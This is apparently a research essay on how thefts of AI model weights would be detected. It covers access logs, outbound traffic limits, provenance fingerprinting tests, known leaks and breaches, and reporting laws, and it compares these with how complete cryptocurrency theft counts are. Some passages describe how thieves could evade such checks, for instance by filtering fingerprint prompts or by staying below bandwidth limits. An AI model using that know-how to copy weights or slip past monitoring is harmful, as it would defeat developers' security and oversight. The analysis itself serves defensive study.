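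Even stolen passwords for AI services are easier to notice than copied weights. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a count by the security firm Wiz of at least 14 platforms for building or hosting AI applications that reported security incidents in October and early November 2026. In several cases the thieves sought API keys, which let a program use a model and charge the cost to the key's owner. Wiz followed one stolen key, which somebody tested within 30 minutes. Starting on the fourth day, the thieves made about 800,000 requests with it in 30 hours. Wiz estimated that this case and a similar one cost the victims over $100,000 at list prices, which they would have seen on their bills sooner or later. Someone who has copied the weights can run them on their own computers, so the owner gets no bill.

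### Traces that can exist

| Trace | Who can see it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in an access log | The developer or its cloud host | The log doesn't cover that copy, or nobody keeps it |
| Unusual outbound volume | The developer or its cloud host | Nobody measures traffic from those machines |
| A human source | Journalists, police, intelligence agencies | Nobody who knows about the theft talks |
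| Publication of the files | Anyone | The thief keeps them to himself |
| A rival product that behaves like a copy | Anyone who can use the product | The thief uses the copy privately |

An access log can show which account read which file and when, but servers have to read the weights every time they start. Suppose a developer runs its model on 1,000 groups of servers and restarts each group once a week. The log then gains about 140 legitimate reads a day, and a thief with an engineer's account adds one more. That read stands out only if someone has listed the accounts and machines that normally load the weights and set an alarm for all others, much as the US State Department's team did for applications that opened its mail. The developer also has to keep the log for months, because spies often go unnoticed that long.

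Human sources can reveal unauthorized access that logs do not. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model for selected partners only. Spider's Web's *Ich technologia miała być ściśle tajna. Internet już znalazł dziurę* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group of outsiders got access that day and kept using the model. Bloomberg's source was someone who had access. The group reportedly stuck to simple tasks, such as making websites, to lower the risk of detection. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that anyone had reached its main systems. The group used the model on somebody else's servers and, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy the weights. Their requests could have left entries in the logs of Anthropic or its contractor, but the public learned of the access from Bloomberg's source.

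Owners can also plant traceable data. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly 2 million requests containing secret web links and test login details, then watched for anyone who tried to use them. Links sent to MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, were opened, sometimes weeks later. MiniMax said its security system had stored some links and opened them automatically to check for threats. That may explain many of the visits, but it doesn't obviously explain why one link turned up in a workplace chat channel.

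In the same way, a developer could leave fake login details next to its weights and catch a thief who tried to log in with them. But the weights are only numbers, and running them sends no signal to the owner.

### A terabyte at one gigabit per second

Model weights take up far more space than most secrets, so copying them requires a large data transfer that the owner could measure. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Sending it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

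| Outbound rate | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Storing two bytes per parameter, which is also common, would double these times. Quantisation, which rounds the parameters so that each takes less space, would shorten the times with some loss of quality.

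Whether a developer would notice a terabyte of copied weights leaving its network depends on where it measures traffic. Suppose its data centres send out 100 terabytes on an average day, and the total typically varies by 5 terabytes from day to day. An extra terabyte would not stand out in that total. But the machines that store the master copy of the weights may normally send almost nothing to the outside internet, so a terabyte going from them to an unfamiliar address would be obvious. To see it, the developer has to measure those machines' traffic separately, record where it goes, and keep the records until someone has a reason to look.

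The cloud bill is a poor way to notice that model weights have been copied. Hosts often charge for outbound data, but at a typical list price of about 9 cents per gigabyte, transferring a terabyte adds only about $90 to the bill.

Developers can also limit how fast data leaves their systems. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced that it had begun to do this for the computing environments that contain its weights. It expects large transfers to show up as unusual bandwidth use, which its systems can then block. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief would need about three months instead of two hours. The owner would have many more chances to catch the thief, but only if someone added up the daily transfers, because 11 gigabytes in one day would not look like the theft of a whole model.

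Network measurements don't help if a thief carries the files out on a portable drive. They also don't help if he copies them from a customer or partner that got the weights from the developer, unless that organisation measures its own traffic.

### Recognising a stolen model by its behaviour

If a thief builds a product on stolen weights, the owner may be able to recognise the model through what researchers call model provenance testing. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a suspect model as derived from a base model if someone made it by modifying the base model's weights, for example through further training or quantisation. It counts a model trained from scratch as independent, even if its answers are similar to the base model's.

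A copied model is easiest to detect when the tester has both sets of weights. Training starts from random numbers, and a modified copy retains some of the structure that developed from its parent's starting numbers. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. But a company with a stolen model has a reason not to publish its weights.

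The owner will therefore usually have to work with the suspect's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that works roughly as follows:

1. The tester sends the same short prompts to the suspect and to the model it may derive from.
2. The tester counts how often both continue with the same token (a word or piece of a word).
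3. The tester repeats the comparison with unrelated models, to learn how much agreement is normal.
4. A statistical test shows whether the suspect agrees with its possible parent more often than chance would explain.

In a hypothetical example, unrelated models agree on 400 of 1,000 prompts. If each prompt is treated as an independent trial, that figure would typically vary by about 15 in either direction by chance. A suspected copy that agrees with the original on 620 prompts is 220 above the normal figure, or about 14 times the typical variation. Chance cannot explain that difference, but similar training data might.

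Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models. It found 80 to 90% of the related pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it flagged were related. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, so the largest was about 250 times smaller than the one in the file-size example. The error rates may be different for frontier models (the most capable of their time).

Other tests use prompts designed to bring out a model's peculiarities. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* searches for prompts that make the base model consistently prefer one token over another, then checks whether the suspect model shares those preferences. The researchers tested five base models and about 700 variants, and report a high detection rate with false alarms near zero. *Stemma* (2026) likewise needs only text from the suspect, but the owner must also have access to the original model's token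 scores. It assumes that nobody has altered the suspect or its interface to evade the test. That assumption is reasonable for a firm that has merely ignored a licence, but a thief who knows about such tests may well filter out the prompts.

False alarms matter because the owner would have to check many products. If a test wrongly flags 1% of independent models and the owner screens 1,000 products, nearly all of them independent, the test will flag about ten innocent companies and at most a few guilty ones. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for having no proven limit on such errors. Its method produces a set of possible parent models that contains all the true ones with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee covers only models that the tester included as candidates.

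Even a correct match in behaviour may be the result of distillation, which means prompting a model for answers and using them to train a different model. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that, in Anthropic's most detailed account of the practice, three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. Anthropic could detect these requests because they went through its own servers. A distilled model can resemble the original without containing any of its weights, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of a stolen file. A good fingerprint should distinguish a distilled model from a copied one, but an accused company would still offer distillation as its first defence.

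Courts may want evidence that a rival used the stolen material. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a case in which a rival's product contained the same odd bugs as Autodesk's software, which only wholesale copying could explain. The article suggests that AI products will rarely provide such clear evidence. When the AI company xAI sued its rival OpenAI over secrets that former employees had allegedly taken, the judge dismissed the claims, partly because xAI had not alleged that OpenAI ever received or used the material. The court did not address the harder question of how xAI could have proved use.

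All of the behavioural tests require the owner to send prompts to a suspected copy. If a government or company runs a stolen model only for its own staff, the owner has no public interface to test and would not know which organisation to suspect.

### How known cases surfaced

The best-known leaks of weights became public because someone posted the files.

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights it gave to researchers who applied for access. About a week later an anonymous user on the message board 4chan posted a link to the files. Vincent (2023) reported in The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* that people were soon downloading them freely. Meta could have learned little from its own records beforehand, because an approved researcher's download looks the same whether or not the researcher later shares the files.

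The French company Mistral had a similar experience in January 2024. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face posted weights under the name "Miqu". Other users noticed that the model's answers were much like those of Mistral Medium, whose weights the company had not released, and suspected a leak. About three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised version of an older model, according to Franzen (2024) in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms 'leak' of new open source AI model*. He added that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise a file or trace which customer had it. Mistral could use the watermark only once it had the posted files to examine.

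In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. By contrast, NovelAI, a small company that offers AI-written stories and images, announced in October 2022 that intruders had broken into its code repositories. Its image models were circulating online within a day or so, so the weights were published in this case too.

Thefts of other secrets from AI companies took much longer to become public. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details of how the company designed its technology. He did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual. The public found out in July 2024, when the *New York Times* published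 *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, 2024). OpenAI had known about the intrusion for at least 15 months and had chosen not to make it public.

At Google, most of the delay was in discovering the theft. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He took more than 1,000 files but, as far as the charges show, no model weights. According to US prosecutors, Google first noticed a later upload, in December 2023, and accepted his assurance that he had deleted the material. At the end of that month it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads.

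Ding's uploads had therefore been in Google's records for about 19 months before anyone looked for them. Google still had the records when it looked, unlike Microsoft after the theft of its signing key. Prosecutors made the case public in March 2024, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

| Case | What someone copied | How the public learned of it | Time from first copying or access |
|---|---|---|---|
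| LLaMA | Weights | Posting on 4chan | At most about a week |
| Miqu | Quantised weights | Posting on Hugging Face | Unknown |
| OpenAI forum | Details of AI designs | Newspaper report | At least 15 months |
| Google (Ding) | Documents on chips and data centres | Criminal charges | About 21 months |

### Fireworks and the search for a frontier case

The most recent case involving weights became public without any posting. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies, including the software firms Cursor and Notion, discovered an intrusion on 6 October 2026 and published a notice three days later. According to Infobae, it had at that point found no evidence that anyone had reached models or training data. It corrected this on 9 November. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that for a limited set of accounts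 the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the incomplete models as the weights of unfinished models.

It is not entirely clear which intrusion exposed those weights. Fireworks had a second one on 23 and 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. Claims Journal ties the models to the first intrusion, while *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) links datasets and other AI-related data to the second. Either way, Fireworks knew about an intrusion and had professional investigators at work, but took about a month to tell the public that models were affected. Its customers depended on it for the news. Notion first heard from Fireworks on 2 November and learned only on 6 November that intruders might have reached its customers' data.

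These were customers' unfinished models, and no report says that any belonged to a leading AI developer. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case or specific allegation of an intruder copying a frontier model's weights from its developer. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of any model's weights are known. What the lack of known cases implies about the true rate of theft depends on how likely a theft would be to become public.

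The same article describes letters from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights. Full answers could reveal incidents the companies have kept private, but not ones they did not detect.

### Duties to report stolen weights

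The European Union has the broadest reporting duty of the three places that have addressed weight theft directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show compliance, lists copying weights out of the company as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion can be enough to trigger this duty.

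California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is much narrower on this point. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. They must report "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorised access to weights or copying of them, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a model and used it without causing such harm, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision, even if it had detected the copying.

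New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version covered thefts of weights that clearly increased the risk of very serious harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's, and it appears to cover only thefts that cause death or injury, as California's does, but with a shorter reporting deadline.

| Rule | Which weight thefts developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
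|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious breaches, including copying of weights | 5 days after learning of it | The EU's AI Office |
| California | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | State emergency office, or another suitable authority if the danger is imminent |
| New York, from 2027 | Apparently the same as California | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator |

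None of these rules requires the authority to publish each report, so an outside researcher could still see nothing. California's emergency office is due to publish yearly summaries from 2027, without naming companies. A publicly traded developer may also have to disclose a theft under the SEC's rule if it judges the theft material.

These duties apply more clearly to a future theft from a large developer than to any case that has come to light. LLaMA's largest version took roughly 5 × 10^23 calculations to train, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold, and the Miqu model was probably below the threshold too. The hacker at OpenAI took forum posts and Ding took documents, so rules about weights would not clearly have covered either case.

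They also apply only to a theft that the developer knows about or suspects. If a signatory of the EU code had gone through the same investigation as Fireworks, its five-day period would have started on 6 October, when it found an intruder, only if it already had reason to suspect that he had copied the weights. Otherwise the period might have started a month later, or not at all if the logs were gone.

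## How complete the count of cryptocurrency thefts is

At least five firms publish a yearly count of cryptocurrency thefts. Their counts for 2025 range from about 150 to more than 158,000, although all five can read the same ledgers. Most of the difference comes from what each firm counts as a theft.

### Five tallies of one year

Chainalysis counted $3.41 billion stolen between January and early December 2025, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* gives $2.87 billion, and Toti's *Crypto hacks cost $2.9B in 2025 as fewer attacks cause bigger losses* (2025) gives nearly the same total from the security firm SlowMist. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* from CertiK, another security firm, gives $3.4 billion. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026)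 gives the highest total, $4.04 billion.

| Firm | Thefts counted | Total | Total without Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | Nearly 150 | $2.87 billion | About $1.4 billion |
| SlowMist | About 200 | $2.9 billion | About $1.4 billion |
| Global Ledger | 255 | $4.04 billion | About $2.6 billion |
| CertiK | 656 | $3.4 billion | About $1.9 billion |
| Chainalysis | Over 158,000 | $3.41 billion | About $1.9 billion |

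Chainalysis has by far the highest count because it includes thefts from individuals' own wallets. Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025) reports 158,000 of these thefts, and Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* puts the loss at $713 million, or about $4,500 per theft. Without them, Chainalysis's total would be about $2.7 billion, slightly less than TRM's. People who lose a few thousand dollars have little reason to announce it, so this part of the count is probably the least complete.

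Global Ledger's total is high partly because it includes 12 "rug pulls", in which the makers of a crypto project disappear with investors' money. These account for $524 million, and thefts from personal wallets account for another $598 million. Subtracting both leaves $2.92 billion, very close to the totals from TRM and SlowMist. The match may be partly coincidence, because some thefts could belong to both groups and TRM may count the largest personal losses.

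Every firm counts the Bybit theft, which makes up between 36% and 51% of each total, so the totals differ more proportionally when it is excluded. Global Ledger's total is 41% higher than TRM's with the Bybit theft and 83% higher without it.

The first half of 2026 had no theft as large as the Bybit theft, and two tallies of its losses differed by about a third. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) reports that $643 million was about 66% of all losses, which implies a total of roughly $970 million. Global Ledger's follow-up, *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026), counted $1.32 billion in 224 thefts. About $280 million of that came from a single phishing victim. TRM may have classed that loss as a scam instead of a hack, which would explain most of the gap.

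### Counting North Korea's thefts

CertiK attributes 79 of the 656 incidents it recorded in 2025 to North Korea, with losses of $2.06 billion. Global Ledger attributes only 10 or 11 (its report gives both numbers), with losses of $1.89 billion. CertiK counts about seven times as many thefts but reports only 9% more in losses. If Global Ledger's cases are all among CertiK's, the other 68 or so averaged about $2.5 million each. How hard a firm tries to attribute small thefts greatly affects its count but barely changes its dollar total.

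Infosecurity Magazine reports that North Korea accounted for 76% of "all service compromises" in Chainalysis's data, meaning thefts from companies and other services. This is almost certainly a share of the money stolen rather than of the number of thefts. The $2.02 billion attributed to North Korea is about 75% of the $2.7 billion that remains after excluding thefts from personal wallets, whereas CertiK attributes only 12% of incidents to North Korea.

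The CertiK report also cites Taylor Monahan, one of the researchers who linked thefts to LastPass, for a count of 263 North Korean incidents between 2016 and early 2026. It values them at $6.75 billion. Chainalysis published the same figure as its own total to the end of 2025, and Asia Times describes that figure as a lower-bound estimate. Two independent totals with different end dates are unlikely to match to the nearest $10 million, so CertiK probably combined Monahan's incident count with Chainalysis's dollar total.

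After the Binance theft, two new cumulative totals appeared:

- Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX gave a minimum of roughly $13.5 billion in The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say*.
- TRM gave $12.8 billion since 2017, of which $7.4 billion was from 2026, according to iProUP (2026).

Barnhart's figure matches Chainalysis's $6.75 billion plus the thefts from Bitget and Binance. That sum leaves out the April 2026 thefts from Drift Protocol and Kelp DAO, which TRM values at $577 million together. Including them should bring the total to about $14 billion. Chainalysis's total up to the end of 2025 is $1.35 billion, or 25%, higher than the $5.4 billion that TRM's figures imply, even though the two firms agree to within 1% on the size of the Binance theft.

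Combining Chainalysis's and TRM's figures produces totals that neither firm has published. Finance.ua's *Хакеры из КНДР похитили криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд в 2026 году* (2026) lists Chainalysis's yearly amounts up to 2025 and TRM's for 2026, which add up to about $14.2 billion. The rise from $2 billion in 2025 to $7.4 billion in 2026 is far too large for the change of source to explain, but such a change could fully explain a 20% rise.

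### How quickly thefts become public

Binance's disclosure lag of 27 minutes is weak evidence of how quickly a typical theft is disclosed. Global Ledger has the best data on disclosure lags because, for each of the 255 thefts from 2025 in its dataset, it recorded when the theft happened, when the thief first moved the coins out of his own wallet, and when somebody first disclosed the theft publicly. It traced the coins on the ledger and compared the results with company announcements, news coverage and security research.

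Global Ledger's *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026), a longer edition of the study, gives the averages. Thieves first moved the stolen coins about 17 hours after the theft, and the first public report came after about a day and a half. In about 195 cases (76%), the coins had been moved before the report. In about 50 cases, the thief had already sent the last of the coins to an exchange or a mixer by then, so tracers and exchanges could not have stopped the laundering.

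In the second half of 2025, thieves had an average head start of 11 hours, measured from when they first moved the stolen coins to when the theft was disclosed. If the averages cover the same thefts, the full lag from theft to disclosure was about 38 hours in the first half of the year and 30 in the second. That is a drop of only about a fifth, so faster reporting, which Global Ledger credits for halving the head start, explains only part of the change. The rest came from thieves waiting longer before moving the coins.

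Disclosure sped up more clearly in 2026. Sypalo and Syrotin found an average lag of 17.7 hours for the first half of the year, compared with 37.2 hours a year earlier, while their count rose from 119 thefts to 224. At least some of the improvement is probably real. The average could also fall if the extra thefts were mostly of a kind that analysts spot within minutes, but contract exploits, in which a thief abuses a fault in a program that holds coins, made up about the same share in both periods (70% and 67%).

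The median time between a theft and its public report, or the share of thefts reported within an hour, would be more useful than an average, which can't show how many thefts become public almost at once. The fastest report of 2025 came four seconds after the theft, presumably from an automatic alert.

More importantly, Global Ledger acknowledges that its sample contains only thefts that somebody recognised. The firm also analysed each half-year using only the disclosures available within that period, so the first half of 2025 would apparently omit a June theft that came to light in September. Under that rule, no lag in the sample can exceed about six months. LuBian's lag was more than four and a half years, and adding it to the 255 cases would raise the average from a day and a half to about eight days.

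### Estimating the missing thefts from two lists

Comparing two lists of thefts can give an estimate of how many are on neither, an estimate that was not possible for intrusions using Mandiant's published figures. Biologists call the method capture-recapture and use it to count fish in a lake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm lists 150 thefts in a year, a second lists 120, and 90 appear on both. The first firm then found 75% of the second firm's cases. If it also found 75% of all thefts, the total is 150 / 0.75 = 200. The two lists together contain 180 different thefts, so 20 would be on neither.

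This works only if the first firm is no better at finding the second firm's cases than at finding the rest. Lists of cryptocurrency thefts probably don't meet this condition, because the firms read the same posts on X and the same company announcements. Suppose there were 300 thefts, again an invented number, and public reports mentioned only 180. One firm finds 150 of the 180 and the other finds 120. If each misses reported cases at random, 100 should appear on both lists, and the formula gives 150 × 120 / 100 = 180. This estimate counts only the publicly reported thefts and leaves out the 120 unreported ones.

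The bias is strongest when both lists contain the same famous cases. If all 11 of Global Ledger's North Korean thefts are among CertiK's 79, the formula gives an estimated total of 79 × 11 / 11 = 79, which would mean that CertiK had missed none.

Some errors push the estimate up instead. If the firms record ten of the 90 shared thefts under different names and nobody matches them, the formula gives 150 × 120 / 80 = 225. The estimate would also be too high if only one firm counted rug pulls or small losses, because those cases would look like thefts the other firm had missed. Anyone comparing TRM's list with Global Ledger's would have to apply one definition to both and then match the cases one by one. The published totals don't include the number of shared cases.

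A better second list would come from people who find thefts without relying on victims' complaints. One example is the search for wallets with weak keys that turned up LuBian's coins in 2024. But that search could find only one type of theft, and the researcher was unsure whether he had found a theft at all.

The formula also estimates only the number of missing thefts, not their size. LuBian lost $3.5 billion in December 2020. OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* (2023) reports that Chainalysis's total for 2021, $3.3 billion, was a record at the time, so its published total for 2020 must have been lower. Including LuBian would therefore have more than doubled the losses for 2020 but added only one theft to the count. One omission affects the count much less than the dollar total, and the count is the figure needed to estimate how often thieves succeed.

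### From a count to a rate

Even a complete list of thefts would not give a theft rate, because a rate also needs the number of firms at risk. If 200 firms lose coins in a year, the observed rate is 0.1 with 2,000 firms at risk and 0.01 with 20,000. Firms at risk are hard to count because the ledger shows addresses, and one owner may have thousands of them. The Coldcard thieves, for example, emptied more than 8,600 addresses that belonged to about 190 victims. Small or anonymous teams also built many of the programs that hold coins, and Sypalo and Syrotin could not reliably classify the victim in 57 of their 224 cases.

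The ledger also doesn't record failed intrusions. The 57 attacks that Binance says it stopped in 2026 are known only because Binance mentioned them. Attacks on programs that run on a blockchain are a partial exception, because Ethereum records some failed transactions. An attacker who gets into a company's network but never reaches the keys leaves no trace on the ledger, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of intrusions succeed.

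The ledger shows how the thieves got in for only some thefts. In a contract exploit, the faulty program and the thief's commands are usually on the ledger, so analysts can replay the attack. Global Ledger classed 162 of its 255 thefts as contract exploits. Another 34 involved stolen private keys, and for these the ledger shows only a valid signature. In 30 more, the victim approved a harmful transaction. The Bybit theft is in this last group, although the approval was only the final step of an intrusion that began on a laptop at another company.

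These categories matter when comparing cryptocurrency theft with data theft, because a contract exploit doesn't require access to anyone's private systems. The thefts most like a break-in at a company are among the 64 that involved stolen keys or harmful approvals. Those 64 are about a quarter of the total, and some of them were frauds against individuals.

### Thefts by insiders, and hacks that owners stage

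The tallies also include cases in which no outsider broke in. Rug pulls are the clearest example, because the people who take the money run the project. Removing the 12 rug pulls from Global Ledger's sample would lower its count of thefts by 5% and the total value stolen by 13%.

Insider theft is harder to classify as intrusion. The crypto project Munchables lost $62 million when an insider installed a malicious program. CertiK lists this among the thefts by North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Such a thief has legitimate access as an employee but is also a foreign agent, so a count of intrusions could reasonably include or exclude the case.

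An owner can also stage a hack by sending customers' coins to a new address he controls and announcing a robbery. The transfer would look the same as a real theft. Tallies rely heavily on victims' statements, so they could easily include a staged hack, and would keep it unless someone later traced the coins to the owner or an employee revealed the fraud. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often this happens.

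Investigators also make the opposite mistake of blaming insiders for outside intrusions. According to CertiK, investigators of at least five major exchange hacks first suspected an inside job because the thieves knew so much about the company. Outsiders who have spent months reading a company's internal messages would know as much as an employee. A tally that classifies each theft in its first week will therefore misclassify some cases in both directions.

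Whether to include some other cases depends on the purpose of the count. Attackers sent $84 million from the exchange Nobitex to addresses that nobody can spend from, apparently as a political gesture. The lending service Loopscale got everything back after promising the attacker not to take legal action. Both belong in a count of successful attacks, even though neither ended with the attackers keeping the coins.

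### How analysts infer who did it

The strongest on-chain evidence of who committed a theft is the reuse of addresses. Global Ledger found that the same wallets were used to launder funds stolen from Bybit and two smaller exchanges, WOO X and BigONE, which suggests that the same people handled all three. As with Binance, this links a theft to North Korea only if investigators were right to attribute one of the other thefts to it.

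Resemblance between thefts is weaker evidence. The first feature Global Ledger lists as a reason for suspecting North Korea is a large theft, typically of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Sypalo and Syrotin then report that the average North Korean theft in early 2026 was about 46 times as large as the average of the others. Some of that difference may result from how thefts are attributed, because analysts who expect North Korea to steal large amounts will look for it first in large thefts. Only four of their 224 thefts had a confirmed North Korean link, and they acknowledge that more of the thefts may have one.

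Another feature on the list, a delay before the thieves move the coins, doesn't distinguish North Korean thefts well. Global Ledger calls North Korea slow because its thieves waited 54 minutes on average in the second half of 2025, while 58% of all thieves moved the coins within 15 minutes. But the average for all thefts in those months was nearly 19 hours, so by that measure North Korea was fast. Using Tornado Cash isn't distinctive either, since thieves did so in more than 40% of the 2025 cases. Global Ledger quotes the head of the security firm Hacken, who describes one North Korean group that relies on Tornado Cash and another that never uses any mixer.

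Two of the attributions of the Binance theft rest at least partly on the same evidence. CoinGape reports that Chainalysis's chief executive cited the same link to the Bitget theft as ZachXBT. TRM, which also used intelligence from outside the ledger, wrote in a blog post that it had "high confidence" in its attribution, according to Hindustan Times.

One attribution can determine most of a country's share of a year's losses. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that suspected North Korean attacks made up nearly 89% of losses in 2026 up to the Binance theft, compared with 15% in 2021. TRM estimates North Korea's part at about $7.4 billion, which would put total losses at about $8.3 billion. North Korea very probably did rob Binance, but if someone else did, North Korea's share would fall from 89% to about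 13%.

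## Whether the observed rate should be scaled up for thefts that leave no trace

A researcher might use a good estimate of the theft rate for cryptocurrency firms as a base rate, or starting point, for forecasting thefts of model weights. If that rate already covers hidden coin thefts, raising it to account for hidden weight thefts would be a mistake. Most large coin thefts become public and most weight thefts probably would not, but that difference doesn't make weight thefts more frequent.

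Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- The true rate of weight theft, λ, is how often thieves copy a developer's weights, whether or not anyone finds out.
- The rate of publicly known weight theft is d × λ, where d is the chance that a theft becomes public.
- An absence of reports is evidence about λ. It is strong evidence only if d is high.

λ is the rate to use for estimating how many models thieves have copied, and d × λ is the rate for predicting how many thefts will be in the news. The rates and probabilities in the worked examples below are invented to show the arithmetic.

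### Dividing by d corrects the data a rate came from

The correct calculation has four steps.

1. Known cryptocurrency thefts run at 0.0475 per firm per year.
2. The chance that a coin theft becomes public is 0.95, so the true rate is 0.0475 / 0.95 = 0.05.
3. The researcher assumes that weight thieves succeed as often as coin thieves, so λ for weight theft is also 0.05. This assumption may be wrong, but it is about thieves and their targets, and visibility doesn't enter into it.
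4. The chance that a weight theft becomes public is only 0.2, so known weight thefts should run at 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

It is a mistake to divide by 0.2 in the last step and conclude that the true rate of weight theft is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. Dividing by d corrects for thefts that never became public. The researcher already made this correction in step 2, using the d for coin thefts. The cryptocurrency data covers only coin thefts, so it has no missing weight thefts to correct for.

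Suppose the Bitcoin ledger became unreadable overnight. Thieves would steal about as many coins the next day as the day before, but the public would hear about fewer of the thefts, so d would fall. Dividing the old true rate by the lower d would imply that thefts had multiplied, when they had only become harder to see. This error grows without limit as d approaches zero. With d at 0.02, the division gives 2.5 thefts per firm per year.

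Dividing the observed rate by the share of cases that become known is right when the data cover a kind of theft that usually stays hidden. If there are 0.01 known cases of espionage per firm per year, and one case in five becomes known, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05 cases per firm per year.

| Starting rate | What it describes | Correct step | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0475 | Known coin thefts | Divide by 0.95 | 0.05 |
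| 0.05 | All coin thefts, known or not | None | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | Known espionage thefts | Divide by 0.2 | 0.05 |

Mistakes are easier to make with mixed data, because each source has to be corrected with its own d before the counts are combined. For example, a dataset might contain 19 known coin thefts from 400 firm-years (one firm-year is one firm observed for one year) and 10 known espionage thefts from 1,000 firm-years. Dividing each count by its own d (0.95 for coin thefts and 0.2 for espionage) gives 20 and 50 thefts, or 70 in 1,400 firm-years, which is again a rate of 0.05. Pooling the 29 known thefts first gives a rate of 0.021, and dividing that by 0.2 gives 0.10, twice the correct rate.

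The difference matters a lot over several years. If thefts happen independently and at a steady rate λ, the chance of at least one in T firm-years is 1 − e^(−λT). For five developers over five years (25 firm-years), that chance is 71% with the true rate of 0.05 and 99.8% with the mistaken rate of 0.25. With the correct rate and d at 0.2, the chance that the public learns of at least one theft is only 22%.

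### Whether secrecy changes how often thieves succeed

Someone could defend the higher figure without dividing by d, by arguing that thieves succeed more often when nobody can see them. That is a claim about λ itself, and it could be true. But to raise λ from 0.05 to 0.25, secrecy would have to make successful thefts five times as common, and there is no reason to expect the effect to equal 1/d.

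An exchange that loses its coins knows about the theft, and other exchanges can read about how the thieves got in. For example, Ronin had a withdrawal cap by the time of its second loss, in 2024, which limited the damage. A developer that doesn't know its model weights were stolen has no such reason to change anything, so the same method may work again on it or other developers. This could raise the rate of both first and repeat thefts.

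How much undetected theft raises the rate depends on how much firms learn from the thefts they do know about, and the cryptocurrency record suggests they may not learn much. Twenty months after the Bybit thieves got in through a software developer's laptop, the Binance thieves got in through engineers' laptops. Security specialists also doubt that a known theft of model weights would lead to fast improvement. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) polled ten workshop participants on what the US government would do if it found out that China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills. They gave a 32.8% chance that the government would urgently raise security to the highest level within six months. Smaller improvements are more likely, so the poll doesn't show that firms would learn nothing.

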